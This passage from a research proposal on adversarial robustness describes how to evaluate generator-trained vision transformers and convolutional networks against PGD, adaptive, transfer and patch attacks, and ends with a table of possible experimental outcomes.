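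Running PGD for more steps does not replace testing with different attacks. Zhao and colleagues concluded from their 1,000-step test that 100 steps were enough to judge robustness. But Croce and Hein showed that the loss under ordinary PGD soon stops rising, even when a better attack could raise it further.

#### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included attacks designed for the defence, but the new attacks still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below the claimed level. They used known techniques and were usually simpler than the original attacks, but no single strategy worked against all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded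 that people have to adapt such attacks by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues found that when several papers combined a new defence with adversarial training, the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone. Their explanation, which applies directly to generators, was that a classifier won't resist strong attacks if the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples.

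For a generator-trained ViT, researchers could try at least these four attacks:

- PGD that starts from the generator's own perturbation as well as from random points.
- A feature attack, which makes the ViT's internal representation of an image resemble that of an image from another class.
- An attack on the attention scores before the softmax, in case the attention weights have almost no gradient.
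- A new generator, trained for much longer against the finished classifier.

Experimenters should put as much effort into attacking the PGD-trained classifiers as the generator-trained ones. If they design custom attacks only for the generator-trained classifiers, those classifiers' accuracy will fall further and the comparison will be unfair.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If researchers change the defence in response, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to a test set, which should play no part in development.

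They also advise scoring each image by the most successful attack against it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 4 out of 10, and another on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy. An attacker who can try both attacks will fool it on seven images, so the robust accuracy is 30%.

Even careful researchers may miss the strongest attack, so they should publish the trained weights for others to test. The RobustBench leaderboard accounts for stronger attacks found later by listing each defence's best-known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*.

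#### Transfer, patches and gradient masking

The core experiment already produces the models needed for transfer attacks. Wang and Yu found that perturbations were usually most effective when they came from a network trained by the same method with another seed, so each classifier should be tested on perturbations from the models trained with the other two seeds. It should also be tested on perturbations from models trained by other methods, because these can be more effective. On SVHN, Wang and Yu's generator-trained classifier kept 81.68% accuracy under PGD perturbations from a network trained by the same method, but only 57.52% when they came from a PGD-trained network.

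*EasyRobust* mentions ImageNet-Patch, a dataset of images with adversarial patches. The patches are fixed in advance, so the dataset works as a transfer test. Researchers also need to compute patches for each trained classifier. These patches must cover the same share of the image for the ViT and the convolutional network.

Most signs of gradient masking would show up in these tests. Researchers should also run an attack with an unlimited budget and count how many gradient entries are exactly zero. During training, they should track accuracy under both FGSM and PGD to catch catastrophic overfitting.

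### Possible outcomes

"Matches" here means that the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the limit the researchers chose in advance:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The generator matches PGD on both classifiers, and C is close to zero | The scheme carries over to this ViT |
| The generator trails PGD by a similar amount on both | Attention isn't the obstacle, but the generator isn't a good substitute for PGD on either design |
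| The generator matches PGD on the convolutional network but trails it on the ViT | The scheme doesn't carry over in this form, and the amortisation gap should indicate whether to change the generator |
| The generator beats PGD on the ViT only | Generators may suit attention, or the ViT's PGD baseline may need better tuning |
| The gradient-fed generator matches PGD on the ViT, but the image-only one doesn't | The generator needs information about the ViT's current weaknesses |
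| FGSM training does as well as the generator in the same time | The second network adds cost without adding robustness |
| The generator-trained ViT does well under PGD but badly under AutoAttack or an adapted attack | The apparent robustness comes largely from gradient masking or a weak test |
| The ViT resists faint noise but not patches | The scheme carries over only for the kind of change the generator produced |
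| The generator matches PGD on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet | The scheme works on small images, but the generator may be too weak or too expensive for larger ones |
| Results vary more between seeds than between methods | The experiment can't settle the question without more seeds or steadier training |
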